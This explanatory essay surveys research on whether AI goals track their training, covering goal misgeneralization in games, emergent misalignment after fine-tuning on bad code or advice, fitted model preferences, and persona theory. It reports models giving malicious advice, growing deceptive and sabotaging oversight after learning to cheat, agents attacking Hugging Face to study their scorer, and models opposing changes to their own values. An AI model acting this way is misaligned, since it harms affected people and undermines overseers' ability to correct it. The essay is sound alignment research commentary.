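If training picked goals more or less at random, systems with the same training would have unrelated goals, and people who knew how the training worked could rarely guess them. Since 2021, researchers have looked for the goals of trained systems in video games, in chatbots they deliberately corrupted, and in language models' choices between possible states of the world. These experiments give some idea of whether the goals are scattered over the whole space or lie close to human concepts and to what the training rewarded, though nobody designed them to test premise 4.

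### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this "goal misgeneralization", meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded.

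The agent still picked up many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose at random among different ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Each level ends in a wall, so "run right" and "reach the wall" fit the training equally well. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept running. The training method uses a second component, the "critic", which estimates how much reward the agent can expect. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and they hardly changed when the researchers removed the coin. The two components had therefore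 learned different wrong goals.

Three other games gave similar results:

| Game | What earned reward in training | What the agent pursued in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese, always in the upper right corner | The upper right corner |
| Maze with lines | Reaching a yellow line | Usually a yellow gem (89% of the time) instead of a red line |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, with keys in short supply | Every key, although half of them were useless |

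These mistakes also recurred when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. This counts against even the weaker form of premise 4, that training picks more or less at random among the goals that fit. If three goals fit equally well and each training run picked one at random, the chance that five runs would all pick the same goal would be $3 \times (1/3)^5$, or 1 in 81. Training seems to favour particular substitutes for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expected it to favour substitutes that are simpler to learn or that give the agent more frequent feedback.

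When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area during training. In both games, the researchers knew which rival goal they wanted to rule out. Varying the coin's colour instead of its position would probably have left the agent still running right.

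These experiments can detect only the goals that researchers thought to test for. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain some of the same behaviour. Their agents were also small networks with no knowledge of anything outside their games, so they could not have pursued goals such as making paperclips or scheming against their trainers.

### From bad code to bad character

A language model has read about nearly everything people want, so many more goals are available to it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they found it most clearly in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,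 an open model. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 requests with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers and tested them on 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong advice in any of the eight fields had this kind of effect, while training on correct advice did not.

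The change is surprisingly large, but it isn't arbitrary. After fine-tuning, the models moved from one kind of bad behaviour to others that people would also call bad, rather than to some unrelated interest.

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of the bad behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning, and from these found ten that most strongly controlled the behaviour. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

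This helps to explain why narrow training had such a broad effect. Picking out one feature from 2.1 million takes only about 21 bits. "Act like a villain" may therefore be a very simple change for the network, whereas "give bad advice about cars and behave well otherwise" also has to specify when the bad behaviour should stop. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, but rewarding wrong answers still made the model broadly malicious. They concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the models' written reasoning included references to a "bad boy persona".

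Several results limit how much we can infer from this:

- **Ordinary data weakens the effect.** In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned six smaller models on a mixture of half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time.
- **Realistic training gives milder results.** When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.
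- **The repair may be less impressive than it looks.** Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly fast recovery in another model after 40 examples of good financial advice, but those examples were much longer than the bad ones. The fast recovery largely disappeared once they made the lengths similar. They tested only one base model.

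The tests also measure malice. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A model that didn't care about people but had no reason to say anything nasty would have passed.

### What language models prefer

Emergent misalignment involves models that researchers deliberately spoiled. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences that ordinary training leaves behind. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers. It gives each outcome an average utility $m$ and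 a variance $v$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To predict the choice between outcomes $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

The predicted chance that the model chooses $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For example, if the two averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, that chance is about 84%.

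A model that chose between outcomes by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The largest models showed such cycles less than 1% of the time. When the researchers let models answer freely, for instance by naming a painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

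Consistent preferences could still be random, but the models also resembled one another, increasingly so as they became more capable. If two models had independent random scores for 500 outcomes, centred on zero, the similarity between their scores (on a scale from -1 to 1) would typically be within about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, of zero. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learned from much of the same text. The resemblance is strong evidence against independent random draws, but it also means that 23 similar models aren't 23 independent tests of what training does.

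Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare the value of lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of lives from country $X$. If $a$ is the same for two countries, the model is indifferent between them when the ratio of lives is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked outright, it might deny having such preferences.

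GPT-4o's apparent exchange rates are unfair, but they concern how much people matter relative to one another. A random utility function would be as likely to rank more deaths above fewer as the reverse. The logarithmic curve is also odd, because it makes saving ten people instead of one as valuable as saving ten million instead of one million. With returns that diminish so quickly, even a small concern for people could matter.

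### Whether the preferences survive a change of question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the exchange rates depend heavily on forcing the model to choose. When they let GPT-4o say it was indifferent, it valued lives from different countries equally. A forced choice can turn a very weak tendency into a preference. If a model has no real view but picks the second country 60% of the time, the fitted curve will still give that country a higher utility.

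They also gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. Some of what looks like a model's values may therefore come from how the questions are formatted.

Studies of newer models suggest that mere rewording now matters less:

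- *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical dilemmas. After rewording, the models departed from their usual decision in fewer than 9% of trials, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% found by repeating the same question.
- *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared rewording with a change in deployment context, the setting in which someone uses the model. Rewording significantly changed the decisions in 10% of the comparisons, and a new context did so in 37%.
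- *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that all seven models it tested gave different advice about risk when the same facts appeared as losses instead of gains. The average shift was the same after the researchers had rewritten the questions in a conversational style.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between having coherent economic preferences and being unaffected by economically irrelevant features of a question. The original criticism therefore needs refining, because today's models often give the same answer to a reworded question, though the setting and the framing can still change their preferences a good deal. An agent whose preferences depend on its setting doesn't have the single fixed goal that the old argument assumes, but it may still have values, as people do even though framing affects them too.

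A consistent ranking may not show what a model will do, either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices it set aside for testing. Yet its subtitle describes a "utility-behavior gap". A final goal has to guide action, so a ranking that a model only reports would not be one.

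### Characters from the training text

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed an explanation for many of these results in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In their account, a language model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to imitate the many kinds of people and characters who appear in it. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with.

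On this view, each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Someone who slips security flaws into another person's code is probably careless or malicious, so training on such answers pushes the Assistant toward those traits. When the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answer shows only that the Assistant follows instructions, and models trained on these examples don't become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

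Researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model's continuation described that goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded paperclips. They think the model had learned that the Assistant is an AI and took the goal from stories about AIs. If so, language models are unusually likely to express this goal because people have written so much about AIs that make paperclips. Counting all possible goals would not have predicted that likelihood.

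Under this theory, Marks and colleagues also expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, not from alien drives. Premise 4 would then be badly wrong for these systems, since their goals would come from the range of characters people have described. That wouldn't make the systems safe, because a megalomaniac's goal, for example, may require people to exist as his subjects without requiring that they do well.

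Researchers don't yet know how much of an AI's behaviour the theory explains. The possibilities range from a network that has no goals of its own and only simulates the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program, to one that has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a text in which a user tossed a coin to decide between a task that Claude likes and one that it strongly dislikes. The model had to continue the user's words. In one version, it gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. It usually favoured the preferred task across 50 versions, whereas the same model before its assistant training gave each result about half the time. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected what the model wrote as the user, but Marks and colleagues don't think this settles how much the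 theory explains.

They also point out that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so those networks pursue goals with no characters to imitate. Language models may also rely less on characters as developers give them more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues had no sense that this happened in 2025, when such training grew substantially, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

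### Agents that studied their scorer

Much of this reinforcement learning uses an automatic scorer that decides whether the AI has completed a task. The AI might therefore come to care about the score instead of the task. There is some evidence for this from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the attack. They concluded that it "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and not by a wish to steal the answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

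Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, and they call their answers preliminary. Their finding is also about what the agents wanted to know, which needn't be what they wanted for its own sake. An agent might study its scorer because it wants a high score, because it wants to finish its task, or because it has some unrelated goal that depends on passing. In the first two cases, the agent's goal is very close to its training. Carlsmith's account of scheming would predict the third, but the finding doesn't specifically support it.

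### How much comfort closeness gives

Someone who knew how these systems were trained could have predicted most of their mistakes. An agent that always found its coin on the right learned to go right, and a model that learned to give bad advice began to behave badly in other ways. Some of this pattern arises because researchers tend to find the mistakes they test for. Even so, the pattern would be very unlikely if training drew goals at random from the whole space of possible goals.

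A goal close to the training objective protects people only if that objective is about people. Suppose there are a million possible goals, ten of which require human welfare, and training always produces one of the 100 goals closest to what it rewards. If developers reward good care of patients, perhaps eight of the ten are among those 100, so a random choice among the 100 would produce a goal that requires human welfare 8% of the time. If developers reward software that passes its tests, perhaps none of the ten is among them. In neither case does the probability equal 1 in 100,000, the share of all possible goals that require human welfare. An AI whose only goal is a high score on its software tests has a goal very close to its training objective, but that goal gives no more weight to human welfare than the goal of making paperclips does.

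Mistakes are easier to find and correct when the learned goal is close to the intended one. The coin experiments needed only a small change to the training levels, because the researchers could guess what the agent had learned. This is harder when the two goals differ only in situations that the trainers can't safely create, such as one where the AI could take control of its own scorer.

Far more capable systems might have different goals, or the same goals with different results. A model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of its goals if it understands why someone is asking. Mazeika and colleagues found mixed trends in models from early 2025 or before. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force. They were also more opposed to any change in their own values. If both trends continued, they would lead to an AI that opposes coercion but doesn't want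 to be corrected, which would be good only if its other values were good.
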